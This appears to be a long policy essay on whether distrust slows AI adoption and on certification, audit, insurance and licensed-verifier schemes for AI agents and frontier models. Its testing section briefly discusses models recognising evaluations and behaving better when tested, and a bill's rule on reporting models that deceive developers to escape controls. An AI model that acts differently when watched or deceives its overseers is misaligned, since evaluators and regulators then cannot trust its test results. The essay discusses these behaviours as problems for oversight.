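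Maryland requires certification for plug-in solar systems of up to 1,200 watts, but those of 391 watts or less are exempt from any certification condition that would mean altering the building's wiring, according to the Maryland Public Service Commission's *Balcony Solar*. At 120 volts, 391 watts is 3.3 amps, slightly less than a German system adds to its circuit. Customers must notify their electric company but do not need its approval. If these small systems sell much better in Maryland than in states without the exemption, then the cost of meeting UL's standard was holding buyers back even after the standard had been written.

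## Is distrust slowing the adoption of AI?

Utah's law made households wait for certified solar panels, but AI chatbots needed no certification before the public could use them. If distrust is slowing AI adoption, it could be distrust among consumers, businesses, regulated professions such as medicine, or governments that can restrict the most capable models, and the evidence differs for each group.

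### Consumers who use AI without trusting it

Few Americans expect AI to benefit society, yet the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults about AI in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly.

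Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Earlier AP-NORC polling found that young adults were also leading the way in adopting it. This is some evidence that distrust doesn't strongly reduce use, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because young adults might use AI even more if they trusted it.

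AI can be both widely used and widely distrusted, partly because people can distrust its effect on society and still find it useful themselves. The AP-NORC poll measured opinion on the pace of AI across the country, which nobody can change by giving up a chatbot. An office worker may fear that AI will destroy jobs and still use a chatbot to keep up with colleagues, and certifying the chatbot as safe would not address that fear.

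People can also use a tool without trusting all of its answers. In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 35% of adults said their household used AI to find information, but only 14% trusted that information, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). Someone who asks for a recipe can judge the answer and loses little if it is bad. Mistakes about health do more harm, yet ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports that more people are asking chatbots about health too.

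### What businesses say holds them back

The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that the bureau then had to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question because of an executive order. Under the new wording, the share for 1 November was 25.0%. Among companies with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October.

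Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Part of the gap comes from company size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Only about 10% of businesses answered that survey, so its figures are less certain than its 117,000 responses might suggest.

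Businesses have adopted AI about as fast as they planned to. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it in the first half of 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026), and by late June 21.7% were using it. Distrust could already have limited those plans, but it doesn't seem to have made many companies abandon them.

The most detailed ranking of obstacles comes from *AI Adoption Research*, for which the British government's technology department (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, when 16% used AI. DSIT asked each business which obstacles had kept it from adopting AI and how significant each one was. The last column is the product of the two answers.

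| Obstacle | Businesses that named it | Share of those who called it significant | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools for developing models | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

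Businesses were more than twice as likely to see the lack of a use for AI as a significant obstacle as they were to see ethical concerns as one. DSIT calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier, but that is true only among the businesses that had them. The concerns also included job losses, which a safety certificate would not prevent.

DSIT's researchers then interviewed 100 of the businesses. Most said their doubts about AI's trustworthiness had neither prevented nor delayed their use of it, though some had held back because of concerns about data security. Several wanted clearer industry standards or a list of approved tools with good reputations, so there is some demand for certification.

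American businesses give similar answers. The Census Bureau recently began asking businesses why they don't use AI (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). In North Carolina, 63% of businesses with no plans to use AI said it did not apply to their work, according to NC Commerce. About 22% cited privacy or security, 13% thought the technology was not mature enough, and only 7% cited cost.

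The results look quite different for companies that wanted AI and then decided against it. When Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asked these companies for their reasons in 2025, about 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. These companies matter most to the argument that safety enables adoption because they were close to adopting. Certification would do little for a construction company that sees no use for AI, but it might persuade a bank that has a use in mind and worries about its customers' data. It would help less with legal uncertainty unless courts or regulators took the certificate into account.

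In all these surveys, companies explain their own decisions, and a company can sincerely name a concern even if resolving it would not have changed its decision. None of the surveys measures how many more companies would use AI if someone certified it. An experiment could measure this by offering randomly chosen companies the same AI agent at the same price, with an outside audit for half of them, and comparing how many in each half buy it. A third group could get insurance without an audit, which would show whether companies wanted a safer product or just compensation when it failed.

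### Medicine and the most capable models

By Kent Applied's count, 25.3% of American health care businesses in the latest survey use AI, slightly above average. The health care category includes child care, and the question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only to write letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI spreads very slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as who will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used.

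Epic, a medical records company, made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. A certifier would probably have failed the tool if it had tested it in a working hospital, but not if it had only repeated the internal tests. Strict certification would therefore have slowed the spread of this tool, though hospitals might have been more willing to buy the next one the certifier approved.

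This supports the argument better than the consumer polls do, since safety doubts do seem to be holding AI back in such work. But regulators such as the FDA, which supervises medical devices in the United States, enforce many of the limits. A private certificate can relax those limits only if the regulator accepts it.

The same is true of permission to release the most capable models. CSIS mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Customers' enthusiasm has little effect on such decisions. Proof that the models were safe for their users might not have helped either, because governments usually impose export controls to keep a technology from foreign rivals.

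Public distrust could still affect AI adoption through voters, as it did with nuclear reactors. In the AP-NORC poll, large majorities of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

### Insurers' withdrawal from AI

Insurers are acting on their distrust of AI by seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests, according to CSIS, and more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

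Insurers can choose whether to use an approved AI exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and existing policies generally still cover AI. CSIS's warning that exclusions will slow adoption is still a forecast. A standard exclusion for general liability policies became available on 1 January 2026, and the share of businesses using AI rose from about 18% to 25% over the next ten months. Many companies had probably not yet renewed their policies on the new terms, so the rise is weak evidence that exclusions don't slow adoption.

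A better test is to compare similar companies whose insurance policies renew at different times. A company whose policy renews in January may lose its AI cover months before one whose policy renews in September. If lack of insurance slows adoption, AI use should grow more slowly at the first company during those months.

In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, more than 90% saw a need for AI insurance, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Business customers have good reason to want it, because AI developers typically limit what they owe a customer to one year's fees. But wanting compensation for AI's mistakes doesn't mean a company would refuse to use AI without it.

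CSIS argues that outside verification would bring insurers back because they can't see how customers use AI. That would solve only part of their problem, because insurers also fear that a fault in one popular model could cause losses at 10,000 customers at once. Inspecting each customer would not stop the losses from happening together. Some insurers already offer cover with conditions. Munich Re itself evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance, much as Hartford inspected a boiler before insuring it.

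### Lack of trust or slow organizations

Anthony Aguirre told Canada's parliament that the main barrier to better adoption of AI systems is that "people simply don't trust them", according to openparliament.ca. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI. He rejected the idea that safety and adoption are in tension. He argued that developers should build tools for particular purposes and that an independent body should test each system before it goes on sale.

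Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how long organizations take to change. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners rearranged buildings and jobs around the motors. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Newer figures also show light use. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the American businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

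These companies trusted AI enough to start using it, so slow reorganization explains their light use somewhat better than distrust does. But distrust may also limit AI to tasks where mistakes do little harm. Two thirds of the British businesses that used AI said people did significant checking of its output. If a certificate let them check less, AI would save them more time, and they might use it for more things. That benefit would not show up in a count of businesses that use AI.

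Aguirre's claim also combines two problems, distrust and unreliability. He says people feel they can't rely on AI systems, but an unreliable system is less useful as well as less trusted. If a system often makes mistakes, an accurate test will put buyers off until the system improves.

The claim that distrust is slowing adoption seems most plausible for AI agents, the products that AIUC certifies. In the British survey, 32% of businesses that used or planned to use agents reported significant barriers, compared with 18% of those that used or planned to use tools that generate text. Those barriers included skills and cost as well as trust, so the difference is only weak evidence that distrust is slowing the adoption of agents. The surveys do not support calling distrust the main barrier for the average business.

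### Whether faster adoption is the right goal

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use an economic model to ask how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be very harmful. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some chance that the new one has disastrous uses, and some sectors will be unable to switch back if a disaster comes. In a simple version, where the two technologies produce the same output at equal quality, a sector should switch only if

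N − O > μλη × [O / (r − g) + (d − 1)N / (r − h)].

O and N are the output from the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g and h, and r is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is today's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the currently believed probability that the new technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the long-run loss from being stuck with the new technology, where d is the damage as a multiple of that technology's output.

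Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so society learns by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times those sectors' output. The formula then gives these shares of the economy that should have switched to the technology.

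| Years after the start | New technology grows 0.6 points faster | New technology grows 1.8 points faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| Time to full adoption | about 43 years | about 59 years |

The better technology should eventually spread more slowly. The damage it can do grows with its capabilities, so being stuck with it becomes more harmful, while a few years' delay loses only a small part of a very large future benefit. Companies would move faster because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve the outcome by temporarily keeping the new technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm.

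These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The 20% figure was set at double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. If the possible damage is small compared with the output, faster improvement justifies more adoption. If every sector can switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one. Requiring hospitals to keep enough trained staff to work without AI could therefore justify using AI sooner.

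The model also assumes that society learns about the danger over time, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Engineers learned about the dangers of boilers mostly from boilers in use, including some that exploded. If AI is similar, society learns less by waiting, and there is more reason to try AI early in a few places where mistakes can be undone. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and add that faster adoption can be best if regulation or something else prevents misuse. Certification that prevented harm could therefore be a reason to adopt AI faster.

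Adoption figures alone can't show whether a standard is worth having. Suppose a standard delays by one year an AI system that would bring its users $10 million a year, and reduces the chance that the system does $300 million of damage to other people from 10% to 5%. The delay costs users $10 million, but the standard prevents an expected $15 million of harm, so it is worthwhile even though it slows adoption. The same delay would be hard to justify for a tool that only drafts advertisements.

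## Certification schemes for frontier AI

A safety standard can justify delaying adoption only if the certifier checks something that makes harm less likely. Companies can already buy two safety certificates for AI, one for agents and one for products that contain AI. Neither covers the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Researchers and legislators have proposed outside audits for those developers, mostly by private firms that a government would license.

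### Two certificates on sale now

AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for AI agents. It has 51 requirements covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing by a firm that sells help with certification. Each year an auditor reviews the company's controls and tests the agent, and the technical tests are repeated at least quarterly. According to Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, the auditor must read the agent's production code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. Schellman became the first authorized auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Other firms have since joined. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* covers the part of the audit that deals with policies and controls.

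The company that makes the agent presumably pays for certification. In return, it gets a certificate to show customers and a link to insurance through Lloyd's of London. The policy's underwriter has to pay claims, but the auditor only earns a fee. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast interview with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, therefore overstates the auditor's risk when it presents the insurance link as giving the tester "skin in the game". If a certified company buys no insurance, nobody who vouched for the agent has to pay for its mistakes. AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, so buyers have to trust its judgment of them.

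UL Solutions issues the other certificate. In October 2025 it published UL 3115, a framework for AI-enabled products that no established standard covers yet. Products that meet it may carry the UL Mark, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certified products in March, an energy management system from Qcells and the smart building platform Omniconn.

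UL Solutions' chief executive, Jennifer Scanlon, said at the launch that establishing the safety of such products was "absolutely vital for fostering public confidence" and for widespread adoption. In its announcement, the company also promised testing for qualities including robustness, security and freedom from bias. But in an interview with Robert Slone, UL Solutions described its current AI services as "entirely through document review", with no physical testing. William Merrill's engineers could overheat or drop a lamp socket when they examined it. A reviewer who reads only the manufacturer's documents can check whether a company has planned for human oversight, but not whether the overseer can stop the machine in time.

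### Audits of whole developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should examine a developer's whole organization. Tests of the released product miss part of the danger, because a model can do harm inside the company before its release and thieves can steal a poorly secured model. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. They would see confidential records and interview staff.

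The proposal grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors therefore can't yet honestly guarantee what many buyers would take "certified" to mean. Many of the contributors work for organizations that test or certify AI, including UL Solutions and AIUC. These organizations would gain business from the proposal, which makes the contributors' frankness about its limits more convincing.

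The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot for verifying AI models, from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), the kind of private checker that CSIS proposed. Each applicant chooses which harms to check for, proposes an acceptable level of risk and explains how it will measure that risk. Two IVOs could therefore verify the same model against different safety standards. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the bill, an earlier version would have had IVOs check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.

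If someone sues a verified developer over an injury or property damage, the developer can offer its verification as evidence in its defense, but only if the IVO had checked for that kind of harm. It can't use the evidence against the state's attorney general, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction. The act does not specify who pays the IVOs.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would require outside checks of the largest developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two committees on 23 July. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

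The bill sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check its compliance with that framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

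The IVO must report at least every six months, to the developer and a new Commerce Department official at the same time. The developer receives no safety mark for a good report, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits. The developer must respond to a bad report and publish a redacted copy, but the report does not automatically stop a release. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

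California's SB 813 would have offered developers a much larger reward, protection from tort liability (the duty to pay people they harm), if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general (Weil 2026, *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). The bill failed this session.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who pays | What a pass earns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
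| AIUC-1 | One agent | Probably the agent's maker | A certificate and a link to insurance | On sale |
| UL 3115 | One product | The manufacturer | The UL Mark | First two passes in March 2026 |
| Frontier AI auditing | A whole developer | Usually the developer, though alternatives are under discussion | An opinion at a stated level of assurance | Only the lower levels are feasible |
| Connecticut pilot | One model | Not specified | Limited use as evidence in court | Starts October 2027 |
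| FRONTIER Act | A whole developer | The developer | Compliance with federal law | Bill introduced July 2026 |
| SB 813 | A developer that opts in | The developer | A shield from lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |

### Competing verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers usually argue that governments know less about AI than the companies they would regulate, and that government rules would soon be out of date. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that a government licenses. Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that opted in would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Several private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

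Ball wrote the paper as a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act for similar reasons, calling for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that can keep improving their methods. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also favors licensing verifiers over writing detailed technical standards into law.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks competition would make independent verification organizations (IVOs) lenient, because a developer that chooses and pays its IVO can switch to a less strict one. He compares this to the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities shopped among credit-rating agencies for favorable ratings. A government could revoke the licenses of lenient IVOs, but Weil argues that a government able to spot them would have little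 need to outsource verification.

That reply seems too strong, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order a second assessment to see whether it reproduces the first. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the threat of losing a license works only if officials discover the failure, and if the danger is a rare catastrophe, they might not discover it until the catastrophe happens.

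The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the job, since one disaster could cost far more than they own. But this protection puts IVOs in nearly the opposite position from Hartford, which paid when an insured boiler exploded.

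Weil's other objection is that much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people other than its customers. He argues that manufacturers can safely pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products because people who buy electrical goods want to be safe themselves, and so reward rigorous tests. But if a rogue model attacks a hospital's computers, the customers who chose the model may not suffer.

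The history of electrical certification only partly supports Weil's argument. In the 1920s, Americans bought millions of irons without waiting for a safety label, and much of the pressure to use listed fittings came from insurers and city inspectors. Fires also spread to neighbors. This evidence weakens Weil's explanation of why manufacturers' fees did not corrupt the laboratory, but it supports his view that someone who pays for the damage should have a say.

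The objection also applies more to some schemes than to others. A bank that buys a certified agent will suffer if the agent leaks its customers' data, so it has a reason to ask whether AIUC-1's tests are any good, but much less reason to ask whether the underlying model could help a stranger build a biological weapon.

### Making developers buy insurance

Weil's remedy is to require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but it would lose money if those specialists were wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, as it already does in other industries. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole operation. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would prompt the insurer to reassess the risk.

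The hardest problem is losses too large for anyone to pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of insurance and faces two separate risks, with the invented odds below.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 5% | 0.1% |
| Damage | $2 billion | $1 trillion |
| Expected damage each year | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected cost to the insurer | $100 million | $10 million |
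| Benefit to society of halving the chance | $50 million | $500 million |
| Benefit to the insurer of halving the chance | $50 million | $5 million |

The insurer has the right incentive to prevent the ordinary accident, but it would not pay $20 million a year to halve the chance of the catastrophe, even though society would gain 25 times that amount. Weil accepts this limit and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could cover.

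Weil also suggests that every frontier developer could owe a share of the damages after a catastrophe, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. The government could take on part of the largest losses, and courts could award punitive damages after near misses. He argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as guarding models against theft and monitoring agents, would prevent many disasters too. He points to a breach in July involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which safeguards and containment failed. The overlap is plausible but incomplete, because some precautions against disaster, such as better screening of biology questions, might hardly reduce an insurer's everyday claims.

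Weil wants public oversight of the remaining danger. That requires officials who understand frontier AI, and he doubts the government could find that expertise to supervise IVOs. Insurance and IVOs therefore look more like complements than rivals. An insurer could handle losses of a few billion dollars, while a licensed verifier with no financial stake in the developer focused on losses nobody could pay for. Weil himself says Congress could link insurance to the FRONTIER Act with an amendment.

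Insurers also have little loss data. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had an accident record, and that they can charge more when they are unsure of the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the report led by AIUC, agrees that insurers shouldn't wait for historical data, because AI is changing too fast for such data to predict much. It suggests using performance test results instead. Insurers would then depend on the same imperfect tests as certifiers. They would have a reason to improve the tests because they pay for losses, but an insurer that underestimates a once-in-fifty-years loss could collect premiums for decades before learning of its mistake.

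Weil cites cyber insurance as another market that began with thin data, but he gives no figures on whether it made customers more secure, and his proposal needs that evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats cyber insurance partly as a warning. Cyber insurers suffered from "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither clearly included nor excluded a new kind of loss, and the report finds the same problem with AI today. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed in one study thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The questions differed, but the results suggest that having money at stake has not yet made insurers examine AI closely.

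The minimum cover would be hard to set. Insurers might skimp on inspection if it were too low, as some British boiler insurers did with token policies. If it were too high, they might refuse to sell, and a developer without a policy would have to stop work. Weil describes pricing a company out of a risky practice as "the system working", which is right if the premium reflects danger. But a premium that mostly reflects the insurer's uncertainty could also hold back a useful and fairly safe model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that businesses could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate. Requiring that much cover next year might amount to a ban.

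### Testing something that keeps changing

The pressure test for steamboat boilers applied the same kind of force that could burst them in service, but at a higher level, and measured their margin of safety in pounds per square inch. After the test, a boiler changed slowly, mostly through wear and corrosion. An inspector's presence also couldn't improve the boiler's performance, although it could improve the crew's behavior. Even with these advantages, the test could miss serious corrosion.

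AI testers have no equivalent of an overload test. A model accepts any request anyone can type, and nobody knows how to rank those requests from mild to severe, so the best testers can do is try a great many. If an agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen hostile prompts without a failure, its true failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1%. (With no failures, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the number of trials.) An agent that received a million such prompts a year could still fail up to 1,000 times. Real attackers also keep trying prompts until one works and then reuse it, rather than choosing at random.

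The results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models and software and people find new uses for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 1.7-fold between quarterly tests, 2.8-fold between six-monthly reports and eightfold between annual audits.

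All the schemes try to deal with this. Connecticut's IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that realizes an earlier finding no longer holds has seven days to report it. These rules help only if the verifier hears about the change, and a developer may not notice that a routine update has altered how a model behaves in unusual situations.

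A model may also recognize that it is being tested, as some recent models have. If it behaves better when it does, a perfect score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Testers can make their tests more realistic or study records of real use, but a more capable model may also be better at telling tests from real use. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a model that deceived them to escape their controls in a way that greatly increased the danger, unless it did so in a test designed to provoke this behavior.

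These problems make it harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. If a model carries out a dangerous cyberattack in a test, it has the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. Tests are therefore better grounds for refusing a certificate than for granting one.

A developer's practices are easier to check. An auditor can find out who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system. These practices change more slowly than the models. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing them periodically and after a major release or accident, and monitoring the fast-changing parts automatically. This division is sensible, but a certificate for good practices would not guarantee that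 any particular model was safe.

### Small companies and open models

The FRONTIER Act would put little direct burden on small companies. Even if an IVO cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.3% of the AI spending at which the requirement starts to apply to very large developers. One of the bill's sponsors stresses that it leaves startups alone, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Ball worries that thresholds based on a model's characteristics will come to include smaller firms as the technology advances. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, which should reduce this danger. Larger companies may mind the inconvenience of the process more than its cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier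 draft.

AIUC-1 could exclude more small firms, although it is voluntary. If certification cost $100,000 a year in fees and staff time, that would be 10% of sales for a startup with $1 million in annual software sales and 0.1% for a company with $100 million. If most large customers required a certificate, the startup would have to pay or lose those customers. Certification could also help small firms, since a bank might consider a startup it had never heard of if that startup were certified.

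Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, fit badly into schemes that certify a model. Ball notes that their developers often can't monitor how people use them and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently at little cost. If a Connecticut IVO verified such a model, thousands of altered copies could soon be in use, with no single operator to report the changes. The IVO could verify only the original version, but few people might be running that version a year later.

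An agent built on an open model is easier to certify because one company runs it and can give an auditor its code and logs. An auditor can also examine a developer's decision to release the weights. The FRONTIER Act would treat such a release as a major change requiring a new report on the model's risks. Refusing to certify any open model would be simple but would push customers toward the few companies that sell access to closed ones.

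Liability shields could create a further barrier for developers who can't afford an audit. Under a law like SB 813, a certified developer would escape some lawsuits that an uncertified rival with an equally safe model would still face, and the rival's disadvantage would grow with the value of the shield. Weil worries that a shield also weakens developers' reason to do more than the certifier asks. Both risks are smaller under Connecticut's rule because a court can consider the verification and still find the developer liable.

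### Who writes the standards, and the antitrust suit

Large laboratories will influence any standard for frontier AI because few others have built such models. Ball expects their practices to become "an industry benchmark for others to follow", and counts this as an advantage. The FRONTIER Act would have developers' frameworks draw on widely accepted industry practices, many of which the laboratories developed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, to which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Insurers have good reason to fear such failures, since three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments. But such a policy would not cover one of the main risks of using an agent.

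Buyers have more say in AIUC-1. Sensiba says that a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies backs it. Buyers benefit from tests that find faults, unlike the saw makers who helped write the table saw standard, but they may care less about dangers to people outside their companies.

Cooperation between laboratories also carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement between competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

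The suit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, not a certification scheme, and it does not establish that the agreement existed. But a strict safety standard could also delay customers' access to new models if every laboratory agreed to release nothing until it passed a test that takes a year. The laboratories would have a stronger legal position if each could release a model as soon as it met the standard, and if competitors could pass by different technical means.

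Ball suggests that laboratories share safety information through a government or private governance body, because sharing it directly could break antitrust law. That body would need the safeguards that standards bodies adopted after their own lawsuits. It could limit the laboratories' share of the votes, publish its answers to questions about the standard and keep people from ruling on their competitors' models. Balanced voting would be difficult at first, since many independent experts on frontier AI have worked for a laboratory or hope to sell audits to one. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between laboratories and auditors.

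### The five questions for frontier AI

The evidence of distrust is strongest for agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. This is a much clearer sign of caution than the British survey's results. But certification would speed up adoption at these companies only if certified agents made fewer errors, or if the companies had been overestimating the errors. There is no comparable evidence that customers avoid frontier models because nobody has audited the developer.

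Developers would usually pay the certifiers, and outsiders would bear much of the loss from a serious accident. Weil's plan would move some of that loss to insurers. Connecticut has not settled who pays the certifiers, so its independent verification organizations could try other arrangements, such as a common fund that pays whichever verifier the state assigns.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new requirements for catastrophic-risk audits, and Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target. A federal standard would save AI developers mainly paperwork and legal fees, because they can sell the same model in every state and file different reports. A boiler maker in 1912, by contrast, might have had to build a different boiler for each state. The saving for AI developers would be larger if states began to demand different safeguards in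 the model itself.

It is too early to know whom the schemes will exclude. Certifiers announce the products that pass, but a useful record would also count those that failed, withdrew or never applied because of the cost. The FRONTIER Act would require annual reports to Congress on the market for IVOs, including barriers to entry for would-be verifiers, but these reports would not cover small developers.

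No one can yet compare adoption with and without certification, because the first UL 3115 certificates date only from March 2026 and Connecticut's pilot has not begun. The pilot could provide the first real evidence. The state must evaluate it by the end of 2028 and may consider its effects on innovation and economic growth. Fifteen months is a short time to see any effect, and developers who volunteer may be more careful or better known than the rest. If more developers apply than the IVOs can handle, the state could draw lots to decide who goes first, then compare how many new customers each group gains while the second group waits.
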